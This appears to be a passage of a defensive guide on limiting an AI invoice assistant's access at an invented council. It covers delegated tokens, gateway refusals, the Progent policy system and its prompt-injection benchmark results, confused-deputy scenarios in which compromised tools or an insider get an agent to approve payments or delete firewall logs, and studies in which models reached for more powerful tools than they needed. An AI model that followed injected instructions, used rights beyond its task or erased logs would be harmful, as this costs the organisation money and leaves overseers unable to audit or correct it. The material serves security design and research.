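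Suppose a works officer asks the assistant what the department spent on gritting last winter. The account the assistant borrows can read payroll, so a broad search may return the gritting crew's salaries along with the salt invoices. If the model receives both, only an instruction keeps the salaries out of the answer. If the retrieval layer filters the search to records the officer may read, the model never receives the salaries, so a hostile instruction in an invoice cannot make it reveal them.

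This advice comes from practitioners and includes no measurements. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post by Rittenhouse about the same joint work with SANS, also promotes the company's monitoring products. The case for filtering does not depend on those products, but filtering requires a retrieval layer that can identify the officer making the request, and the council's service account does not supply that information.

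### Three identities

An assistant can reach the finance system under its own account, under the account of the officer who asked, or through delegated access that identifies both.

An assistant with **its own account** has the same rights whoever is asking, and the log identifies the assistant but not the officer. AWS recommends giving every assistant a separate identity with temporary, limited credentials. A separate identity at least distinguishes the assistant's actions from those of other software, but it does not by itself stop an officer with few rights from using the assistant's wider ones, a weakness known as the confused deputy problem.

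When the assistant uses **a user's borrowed account**, the finance system applies that officer's rights, so the library clerk cannot read works invoices through the assistant. But the assistant can do everything the officer can, including actions unrelated to invoices. The log records only the officer's name, so if a payment goes wrong, the council cannot tell from the log whether the officer or the assistant entered it.

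With **delegated access**, the assistant keeps its own identity and presents evidence that it is acting for a particular officer. The finance system can then apply rules to both and record both. The assistant's rights for that piece of work follow from this rule:

effective rights = assistant's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ task scope

The symbol ∩ means that only rights found in every set remain. Silverlock proposes the same calculation at the start of each task, followed by any further limits the data owner sets. An administrator defines the task scope once for each type of work, and every run of that work uses it.

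Suppose the works officer has rights 1, 3, 5, 9 and 10 from the list of the account's ten rights, along with the right to approve staff leave. Preparing a payment needs rights 1, 3 and 5: reading works invoices, reading works purchase orders and drafting payments. The calculation is:

{1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10} ∩ {1, 3, 5, 9, 10, approve leave} ∩ {1, 3, 5} = {1, 3, 5}

Each set guards against a different mistake. Without the task scope, the assistant could also send email outside the council. Without the user's rights, a library clerk who started the task could read works invoices through the assistant. The assistant's own rights matter if the other two sets are too wide. For example, if somebody mistakenly adds "release payments" to the task scope and a budget officer starts the task, right 6 of the borrowed account allows the assistant to release them.

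Conditions combine in the same way. If the officer may draft payments up to £5,000 and the assistant up to £10,000, the limit for the task is £5,000.

### Tokens for delegated access

The intersection takes effect only once software calculates it and the finance system receives the result. Two extensions to OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another, can carry the necessary information.

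*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines Token Exchange, in which a program presents one token to an authorisation server and asks for another. For the salt invoice, the host software would send one token identifying the works officer and another identifying the assistant. The request would also name the finance system as the destination and state the scope wanted. If the server's rules allow the request, it can issue a new token with the officer as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act", short for actor. If the host software sends only the officer's token, the assistant impersonates the officer, and the finance system cannot tell them apart.

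If the council names several scopes and several destinations in one token request, it is requesting every scope at every destination, so it should request finance and email access separately. The exchange creates no lasting link between the officer's original token and the new one, so if an administrator cancels the original, the new one may continue to work until it expires. One example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute, which limits how long it could work after the cancellation.

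The "act" field can also list earlier programs in a chain. The receiving system must ignore them when it decides on access, so any limits on those programs have to appear in the new token's scope. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft for a further standard, McGuinness (2026) says existing specifications represent these relationships inconsistently across types of token. The council would have to confirm that its authorisation server and finance system interpret the field the same way.

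Rich Authorization Requests replace a short scope label with a structured description of the action. In *RFC 9396*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell give the example of a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a stated bank account. The council could request a token for drafting one payment of £4,200 to the salt supplier's recorded account, instead of one with only the scope "payments.draft". The authorisation server must reject a description that contains unknown fields or lacks required ones.

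These descriptions can still grant more than their writer intended. If one description lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos", it covers both actions on both kinds of data. A program that needs to read contacts and write photos should send two descriptions. Lodderstedt and colleagues also state that there is no standard way to decide whether one description grants more than another, because each system defines its own fields.

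Neither standard specifies what the officer may delegate. According to Biometric Update, the organisation decides this and the receiving system has to enforce it. An older finance system that recognises only service accounts would ignore the extra information.

### A refused call, from request to log

Suppose the council places a gateway in front of the finance system and writes line P2 as policy, along with the rules the assistant needs for its normal work:

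```
allow   read_invoice         when department = "works"
allow   read_purchase_order  when department = "works"
allow   draft_payment        when department = "works"
forbid  release_payment
otherwise refuse
```

The last line would already block a release, since no rule allows one. The explicit "forbid" protects against later edits. If an administrator adds a broad rule allowing all payment actions, a gateway that applies prohibitions first will still block releases.

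The assistant has drafted the £4,200 salt payment. The works officer writes that the supplier is pressing for payment and asks the assistant to send it today. The model proposes a call to the release tool with the draft's number. The host software finalises the full request, attaches a token that identifies the officer and the assistant, and sends it to the gateway.

The gateway confirms that the token is genuine and in date. It then looks for rules about the release tool, finds the prohibition and stops. The finance system never receives the call, and the payment remains a draft. The gateway returns a refusal with a reason, and the model can tell the officer that a budget officer has to release the payment. The gateway also writes a log entry:

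| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:07:32 |
| On behalf of | The works officer's named account |
| Acting program | Invoice assistant |
| Task | Prepare salt payment |
| Action requested | Release payment |
| Object | Draft payment 2217, £4,200 |
| Checked by | Finance gateway |
| Rule applied | forbid release_payment |
| Result | Refused; call not forwarded |
| Linked request | The officer's message of 14:07 |

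Silverlock recommends similar fields and says the record must come from the software that enforces the rule, because text that misleads the model can also distort its account of what happened. Biometric Update adds that the assistant should not be able to edit the log. Without the "on behalf of" line, an auditor would know that software attempted a release but not who asked for it.

The gateway can refuse only requests that pass through it. The borrowed account still has the right to release payments, so the finance system would accept the same request from a script that connected directly with that account. If an administrator removed that right from the account, the finance system would refuse the request too.

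### Progent

The policy above covers one job with four tools. An assistant that does many jobs needs different rules for each, and nobody can write them all in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls against rules deterministically but uses an AI model to write and revise those rules for each task.

A Progent rule allows or forbids a named tool, may set conditions on the tool's inputs, and specifies what happens after a refusal. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Progent applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The check involves no AI model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

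After a refusal, Progent can stop the assistant, ask the user what to do or return an error message. By default it returns a message with the reason and an instruction to try other tools or inputs. This helps the assistant finish legitimate work after Progent blocks an attack. The default is questionable for the council because many models in ToolPrivBench turned to more powerful tools after an error. The message is safe only if the policy blocks those tools too. For payments, the council would do better to involve the officer.

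In Progent, an AI model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside material. If the assistant later learns something that calls for different rules, such as from an email that reveals which documents the user wants, the policy-writing model proposes a new policy. Hostile text could have influenced this proposal, so Progent compares it with the old policy.

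If the current policy already allows every call that a proposed policy would allow, the update only narrows the assistant's rights and takes effect automatically. If the proposed policy allows even one call that the current policy does not, the update is an expansion and Progent requires approval. Progent checks for such a call with a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose the current policy allows drafts of up to £5,000 to the salt supplier. Lowering the limit to £4,200 is a narrowing. Allowing drafts of up to £4,200 to any supplier is an expansion despite the lower limit, because it would permit a £100 draft to a different supplier.

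Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore stay the same or shrink, but never grow:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. An organisation can also set permanent rules that override those for individual tasks, which would suit the council's ban on releasing payments. A permanent "allow" rule also overrides the task's rules, so the council should use one only for actions that are acceptable in every task.

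The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which also wrote the policies. The percentages show how often the attacker's task succeeded.

| Set-up on AgentDojo | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
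| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The assistant completed legitimate tasks at about the same rate with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attackers' tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules eliminated these failures. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the assistant's permissions, so human review need not interrupt every task.

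Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before it saw any hostile text. The 0% result assumes a careful reviewer who rejects unrestricted use of sensitive tools, and busy officers may be less careful. In the automatic runs, the system approved every expansion, so those figures depend on a language model writing sensible rules rather than on good human judgement. When other models wrote the policy, the rate of successful attacks was higher but stayed below 5%.

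Newer models allow fewer attacks even without such a system. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, allowed 6.8% of attacks without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the assistant towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that use only permitted actions. The council could face this type of attack if a supplier's document persuaded the assistant to recommend one valid quotation over another.

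How Progent is set up also affects which tools it covers. Developers can build it into the assistant or run it as a separate gateway. The gateway requires no change to the assistant's code but misses tools built into the host software. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the broader objection that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

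*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen the rules. The expansion check detects such an update, but somebody still has to reject it.

### What permissions leave open

Access rules do not take purpose into account, so they allow some errors and misuse. Suppose the salt supplier sends the same bill twice under different invoice numbers. The assistant is permitted to read both invoices and draft a payment for each, so every check passes and the council might pay twice. The rules would also allow an officer to use the assistant to look through a rival firm's prices for a friend.

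Permitted steps can also combine to produce a forbidden result. The council's account may read payroll and may send email outside the council. A rule that checks each call separately allows both, and together they can disclose every salary. Similarly, a rule that flags any payment over £10,000 does not flag three drafts of £4,000 to one supplier. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling assistants.

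One remedy is to make later permissions depend on earlier actions. In Silverlock's design, an administrator lists protected events, such as reading payroll, and the rights that the assistant loses after each one. When the assistant requests a payroll record, the software withholds it until every enforcement point has confirmed removing the right to send data outside. The assistant cannot regain that right during the task. Silverlock reports no test results and acknowledges that the design does not make every remaining output safe. A salary could still go into an internal email that somebody later forwards.

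Stricter rules also block more legitimate work. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools before a task begins, whatever their inputs. That defence completed fewer legitimate tasks and stopped fewer attacks than Progent, because it had to block a tool entirely or leave it fully open. More detailed rules reduce the problem, but they rely on accurate records. If works and parks buy salt together and a clerk codes the invoice to parks, P1 stops the assistant from reading an invoice that the works officer needs. The officer may then paste the text into the conversation, which bypasses the retrieval filter.

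Silverlock suggests using the logs to adjust the rules. If many successful runs never use a right, the system proposes removing it. If failed runs repeatedly include the same refusal, the system may propose a wider rule. Any change the rule's owner approves applies only to future tasks. The counts alone are poor evidence, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused right may exist for a rare emergency. The council needs someone who knows how the two departments buy salt to decide whether the assistant should read invoices for joint purchases.

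## Why an assistant holds more access than its task needs

The council's borrowed finance account has ten rights, and the assistant's job needs four of them: reading works invoices, reading works purchase orders, drafting payments and sending email inside the council. Preparing a payment takes no email, but the assistant also has to write to colleagues about invoices that do not match their orders. Excess access is the set of rights held minus the set of rights needed:

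{1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10} − {1, 3, 5, 9} = {2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10}

Five of these six rights contradict the planning document.

| Excess right | Line of the plan it contradicts |
|---|---|
| 2. Read other departments' invoices | P1 |
| 4. Read other departments' purchase orders | P1 |
| 6. Release payments | P2 |
| 7. Edit suppliers' bank details | None |
| 8. Read payroll | P4 |
| 10. Send email outside the council | P5 |

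The plan does not mention suppliers' bank details, so an administrator who checked the account only against the plan's prohibitions would miss right 7. It may be the most dangerous of the six. Payments to the salt supplier go to the bank account in the supplier's record. If the assistant wrongly changed that record, two budget officers could approve the correct amount to the correct supplier and the money would still go to the wrong account. The administrator would find right 7 by comparing the account's rights with what the job needs, because nothing in the job requires it.

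A task may have more than one minimal set of rights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, which lists the token scopes that permit each operation. Where an operation has several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose the council's finance system worked this way, and a program could open a works purchase order with either of two scopes. One covers every department's purchase orders, and the other covers all the works department's records, including timesheets. Neither scope contains the other, so both are minimal, yet both grant more access than the task needs.

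### Where the excess comes from

A scope often allows more than the task needs, as "invoices.read" did for line P1. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that the receiving server cannot then tell the action the user wanted from any other the scope allows. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers keep software in repositories. One older kind of token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. GitHub also offers tokens limited to one repository, but the user's next task may be to repair some code, which a read-only token would prevent.

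An assistant that runs on an existing account inherits the permissions the account was given for its earlier job. If the council created its finance service account to run the nightly payment batch and post salaries to the ledger, it had good reasons to let the account release payments and read payroll, but those reasons do not apply to an invoice assistant. The problem can recur after a pilot, when an assistant that works well may go into regular service on its pilot account. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, says organisations intend to restrict an assistant once they understand it better, but rarely do.

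An assistant that works through a person's account gets rights that the person may have forgotten. A works officer who once covered for a colleague in payroll may still be able to open salary records. This does little harm when only she uses the account, because she would have to think of opening them. But when an assistant uses it, a payroll tool may be listed among the model's options on every task, and in the ToolPrivBench tests many models chose a more powerful tool than they needed.

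An account that serves many tasks needs every right that any of them needs. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes this as the usual arrangement in companies. The organisation fixes the credentials at configuration, and they cover every tool the role might require. Even an account with only the rights its tasks need therefore has excess access during any one task. For example, preparing a payment uses rights 1, 3 and 5, and telling a colleague about a late invoice uses rights 1 and 9. An account with only those four rights has one it doesn't need during the first task and two it doesn't need during the second.

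Some steps in a task become known only during the work. The salt invoice may refer to a delivery note in the depot's stock system, which no administrator could have known before the model opened the invoice. Surapani and colleagues observe that assistants are valuable because they can adapt to such discoveries, and that this tempts developers to give them a broad range of tools and credentials from the start.

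Access can also grow after deployment without any change to the account. If the finance supplier adds a function for merging supplier records and the assistant's credential already covers it, the assistant can use the function as soon as it appears in the tool list. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to a customer-support assistant without thoroughly reviewing its rights. An attacker takes over the component and reaches account-management functions, then the neighbouring assistants that handle billing and refunds.

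Finally, rights last longer than the work when nobody has the job of removing them. Institutions have a routine for closing accounts when staff leave, but often have none for when a software project ends. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes correct authorisation at one moment from least privilege over a right's whole life. Every call the assistant makes may be properly authorised even though it still holds in October a right it needed only once, in March. Under line P6, the assistant's access ends with the pilot, but the finance system will continue to accept the credential unless somebody sets an end date or closes the account.

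### What the measurements count

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite figures showing that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had too many rights and that cloud identities used only 1% of theirs. Neither figure comes from AI assistants, and neither was calculated by subtracting the rights needed from the rights held.

For *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues collected 447,238 GitHub workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that runs automatically, for example to test software whenever a developer changes it. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access to its repository unless the developer set something narrower. Only 900 workflows, or 0.2%, contained any such setting, and 62% of those were restricted to reading. The researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

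The researchers argue that most workflows do not need to change the code they test, which is reasonable as a general rule. But they did not check what each workflow needed, and the way they collected their sample favoured repositories where workflows make changes. Some of the 99.8% must have needed write access. The study is much better evidence that developers leave default settings alone. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) later found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed declared no permissions. The two samples differ, so the lower figure does not prove that developers have become more careful.

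The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and promotes a Microsoft product for managing permissions. An identity here is any account used by a person or by software. According to the report, software accounts used less than 5% of the permissions they were granted, and more than 80% of these accounts were inactive, meaning they had used none of their permissions for 90 days.

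Microsoft does not explain how it calculated the average. It also says that more than half of all identities were "super admins" with access to everything, and that the main cloud platforms together have over 40,000 permissions. An identity with all 40,000 would have to use 400 different ones to reach 1%, so the result depends heavily on how finely the platforms divide their permissions. Unused permissions may also be necessary, since a right to restore a database from backup may go unused for years and then be essential. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put use at 2% of 51,000 permissions, so the two reports at least agree on the order of magnitude.

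Research on assistants' own tools is more recent. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 servers built with the Model Context Protocol for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers, system functions such as starting another program in 1,237, file functions in 613 and memory functions in 25. Such servers often run on the user's own computer with few barriers around them, so their code runs with the user's rights. Some of this access is necessary, since a server for searching the web has to use the network, so the counts do not measure how much is excess.

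Two studies compared access with need. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) summarises one of them, in which Felt and colleagues worked out which permissions each function of the Android phone system requires, then checked whether apps requested more permissions than the functions they used required. About a third of more than 940 apps requested permissions they did not need.

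*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an assistant. It classes an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it, or if the assistant can still complete the task after the researchers remove it. When a user asked for a graph of the past week, one skill that records working sessions also sent the report to an outside recipient and collected details of the computer.

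Wu and colleagues' software flagged 8,328 of 68,312 skills as suspect and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. On 200 skills that people had labelled, it scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The study counts only actions that a skill performs and leaves out skills with broad rights they never use, so the share with excess access could be much higher.

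### What organisations say about their assistants

Security companies have paid for much of the survey evidence on assistants' access. Help Net Security's October 2026 article reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It does not name the sponsor, but the only expert it quotes is Illumio's vice-president of industry strategy, so the figures are best treated as a vendor's. Seventy per cent of respondents said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action. Three in four had experienced a security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. For about a quarter, an assistant had accessed data it should not have.

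Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose a definition of what the assistant may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top.

Organisations' confidence that they have limited an assistant's access is also a poor guide to whether they have. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security products, 94% were confident their assistants had no more access than necessary, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it (SecureWorld, *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 2026). Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports the same 33% as a share of assistants rather than of organisations. She says the remaining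 two-thirds rely on broader standing permissions that organisations review periodically, rarely or never.

Shared accounts make it harder to investigate a problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* is named after its main finding, which comes from 228 survey responses in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. All three surveys record what people believe about their systems, and the first two suggest that those beliefs are often wrong.

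### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its broad access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The program passes every access check because the receiving system looks at the program's rights rather than those of the person it is acting for.

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of a procurement agent to which an organisation has granted broad access to reduce friction. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do. Staff are slow to notice because the logs show a trusted identity doing its usual work.

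In another scenario, an organisation gives an assistant write access to its whole file system so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the assistant does both. The insider lacks the privileged group's rights but gets the logs deleted through the assistant. This fits the definition of a confused deputy, although the guidance does not label it as one.

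The two cases need different remedies. Installing patches requires write access to program files but not to firewall logs, so an administrator could prevent the deletion by removing the agent's write access to the logs. Approving procurement is part of the other agent's job, so limiting its access to what the job needs would not protect the payments. The organisation would also have to check who is making each request and whether that person may approve the payment.

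The council's assistant has the same weakness even with only the four rights it needs, unless software also limits each request to the rights of the person who made it. Frameworks for building assistants may not do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits three such frameworks and argues that common defaults treat making a tool available as if it were authorising its use. If a developer makes the payment tool available to the assistant, a separate check still has to establish whether the officer making a request may draft that particular payment.

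### Whether all excess is a fault

The strict view is that any right the task does not need should be removed. Noyan argues that nobody can misuse a credential the assistant does not have, however the model reasons and however clever an attacker is. An unneeded right does not help with the work, and any mistake or hostile instruction could lead the assistant to misuse it.

It is hard to know which rights are unneeded before the work starts. If the council limited the assistant to four rights, the assistant could not open the delivery note in the depot's stock system. The officer would have to find the note herself or ask an administrator for more access. After enough interruptions, the administrator may grant a broad right to avoid further requests, and the assistant would again hold more access than its task needs.

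Asking the user to approve each extension of access has a similar weakness. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding assistant approved 93% of permission prompts. At that rate, a prompt seldom stops an action, and a user who has approved the last twenty requests is likely to approve the next one. The figure does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been sensible.

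Software could instead work out the necessary rights from each request, but it may misread the request. Surapani and colleagues warn that dividing work into tasks can be ambiguous and that someone may manipulate a prompt to request wider rights than the user intended. If an officer writes "sort out the salt invoice", she may want the assistant to draft a payment or query the price. Software that grants only the right to query the price would block a draft she wanted, while granting payment rights as well could allow a payment she did not ask for.

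The council should immediately remove three of the assistant's six excess rights, those to release payments, edit bank details and read payroll, because nothing in an invoice assistant's work could require them. The case for removing access to other departments' invoices and purchase orders is less clear, because works and parks sometimes buy salt together. External email could be useful for chasing a supplier, although the plan forbids it. An occasional use doesn't justify holding a right all year, but the council can grant the right for that occasion, after amending the plan if the plan forbids it.

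### Narrowing rights to the task

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at several levels, which gives the council more choices than granting or removing a whole tool. Software can limit which tools the model sees and check whether the current step needs the chosen one. It can also restrict the tool's inputs, so that the assistant opens only the salt invoice, or hide the supplier's bank details in the result. If the assistant hands part of the work to another assistant, the second should get only the rights it needs for that part.

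MiniScope, a system for authorising tool calls, arranges permissions in a hierarchy according to which scopes contain others, then calculates the lowest-cost set that covers the calls a task requires. The aim is to enforce strict limits without asking the user to confirm every step. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is only one lowest-cost set. In the purchase-order example, the costs would determine whether the assistant can see other departments' orders or its own department's timesheets. The calculation cannot judge which of these matters more, so somebody at the council would have to decide.

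Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) assume in *AgenTRIM* that too few rights can do harm as well as too many. Surapani and colleagues explain that the system reconstructs and verifies what each tool can do before deployment, then filters the available tools at each step and checks calls against the state of the task while the assistant is working. The evaluation used hostile tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Progent's designers also used.

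Such a filter must block attacks without blocking legitimate work. If AgenTRIM hid the purchase-order tool once the assistant had read the order, and the officer then corrected the order number, the assistant could not look up the right order. Surapani and colleagues say researchers should also measure these false denials, the burden on users and the delay. They note that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so, which makes it hard to compare results across systems.

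*Beyond OAuth* reports results for legitimate tasks as well as attacks. Its system, PAuth, breaks the user's request into plain-language slices and derives signed limits from them, including the particular objects of each operation. When its designers tested it on AgentDojo and in a separate deployment of the assistant OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. However, the AgentDojo tasks were written in advance for a benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how PAuth would handle a hurried officer's request to "sort out the salt invoice".

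Wu and colleagues also rewrote each skill they had studied so that an over-privileged action would run only when the user's task called for it. This cut such actions by 88.56%, and the assistant still completed every legitimate task in the evaluation. About one in nine remained, so a council that relied on rewritten skills would still need limits in the finance system.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which an assistant has a small permanent set of rights and can receive others for a limited time. An owner sets the maximum it can receive. A separate program grants the temporary rights, deducts their use from a budget that refills over time, and withdraws them when their time expires or the budget runs out. The model can see how much of the budget each right uses and can return rights early.

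The price rises with the power of the borrowed rights and with the danger of the combination. The proposal gives reading a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. It forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change records. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

cost per minute = total power of borrowed rights ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

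Suppose the council's assistant can always read works invoices, which count as untrusted input because suppliers write them. If it borrows the right to draft payments, it can also change records, so two of the three elements are present. The right has a power of 3, so it uses 3 ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 9, units of the budget a minute. That comes to 45 units if the assistant returns the right after five minutes, and 180 if it keeps it for the maximum 20 minutes. If the assistant then asked for access to payroll, that would add the third element, and the program would refuse however much of the budget was left. It would refuse even after the assistant had returned the drafting right, because the restriction lasts for the whole session.

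This works only if the labels are right. Because invoices contain suppliers' bank details, a cautious administrator might label them as both sensitive data and untrusted input. Drafting a payment would then complete the forbidden combination, and the program would refuse the assistant's ordinary work. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that the session rule can block legitimate tasks. They propose either an exception that the owner approves for one use or a trusted process that cleans the data before a separate session receives it.

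Elastic least privilege is still a concept. In a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, a coding assistant spent 93 units when it borrowed write access only once it was ready to make a repair, compared with 240 when it borrowed all its access at the start. In a simulated attack, the assistant obtained read access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, but the ban on combining certain permissions stopped it from publishing their contents. The simulation does not test whether the prices would influence real models or how often the rules would block legitimate requests.

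Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also point out that a budget limits how long an assistant has access but not how much damage it does, since an assistant can disclose a secret in seconds. They recommend either forbidding any right whose misuse cannot be undone or requiring approval for each use. For the council, these rights include releasing payments and very probably editing bank details.

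## Who has the authority to approve, and what makes an approval valid

Requiring approval for each payment protects the council's money only if the approver has the authority to spend it and knows what they are approving. The finance system's settings don't establish either of these conditions.

### Where authority comes from

A public body's authority starts with statute. In England, for example, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to delegate functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. The elected members use this power by passing a resolution that adopts a schedule of delegations, which lists the decisions each postholder may make and the amounts they may commit. A job description then places a particular employee in the post. Nobody in this chain can pass on more power than they received, so a manager cannot raise an officer's limit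 by writing a higher figure into the officer's job description.

The invented council's schedule has these entries:

| Post or body | Authority over spending |
|---|---|
| Works officer | Orders goods up to £5,000 and requests payments, but approves none |
| Budget officer | Approves payments up to £10,000 |
| Two budget officers together | Approve payments over £10,000 that neither of them requested |
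| Finance committee | Approves contracts over £100,000 before anyone places an order |

A budget officer who transfers to the library service loses her authority over payments that day, even if her login still lets her release them for weeks afterwards. Members of the finance committee can approve a £150,000 contract by voting in a meeting, without having accounts in the finance system. The assistant can release a payment of any size through its borrowed account, but no resolution, schedule or job description gives it authority over any payment.

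### Actual and apparent authority

In the law of agency, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The usual definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, though it is not legislation. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. Someone has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that they may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) points out that actual authority depends on the agent's belief, while apparent authority depends on the outsider's.

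Suppose a works officer orders £12,000 of salt. She knows that her limit is £5,000, so she lacks actual authority. The supplier has never seen the schedule that sets this limit. If the council's website lists her as head of winter maintenance, the supplier can argue that she had apparent authority, because the council created the impression that she could place the order. That argument fails if she made up the title and the council did nothing to support it.

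Actual authority can extend beyond the principal's exact words. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a manager who tells a human assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier at $150 over others at $100 and $75. Since the manager set no price limit, the assistant could reasonably believe that she would accept the cost, and probably had implied authority to spend it. Similarly, a works officer who asks a colleague to prepare the salt payment implies that the colleague may open the purchase order. She cannot imply that he may approve the payment, because the schedule gives her no such power.

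Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A supplier who has taken orders from the same works officer for years may reasonably accept another from her the week after she leaves. Somebody therefore has to tell the supplier that she has left, as well as closing her login to remove her technical permissions.

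These rules are mainly for private dealings. Courts are often more reluctant to hold a public body to something its officer had no power to do, so neither the council nor its suppliers should assume that the rules apply unchanged. Apparent authority also exists to protect outsiders, so it is less likely to protect a finance clerk who could have checked the schedule but released money because a colleague seemed senior enough.

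### Whether an assistant can hold authority

Under the American Law Institute's rule, any person can ordinarily act as an agent, but an AI model is not a person in law. An article in JOLT Digest, on the website of a Harvard law journal, therefore concludes that the provider behind a program can hold or exceed delegated authority, but the program cannot. It relies on the traditional view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

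A model's lack of legal personality is a stronger reason for this conclusion than the fact that nobody can sue or dismiss it. Under the Restatement, a person with limited legal capacity can bind a principal even if that person owes the principal few enforceable duties.

Scholars differ on how useful agency law is for controlling AI agents. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses it to identify problems of loyalty and discretion, but warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid. They would control AI agents partly through the interfaces between programs, rather than through rewards and penalties designed for people, because the agents are software. Such controls can stop the council's assistant from releasing a payment, but they don't determine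 which officer may decide that the council should pay.

### A chatbot's advice and a template letter

Courts and tribunals have dealt with automated statements without settling whether software can hold authority. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund.

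Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

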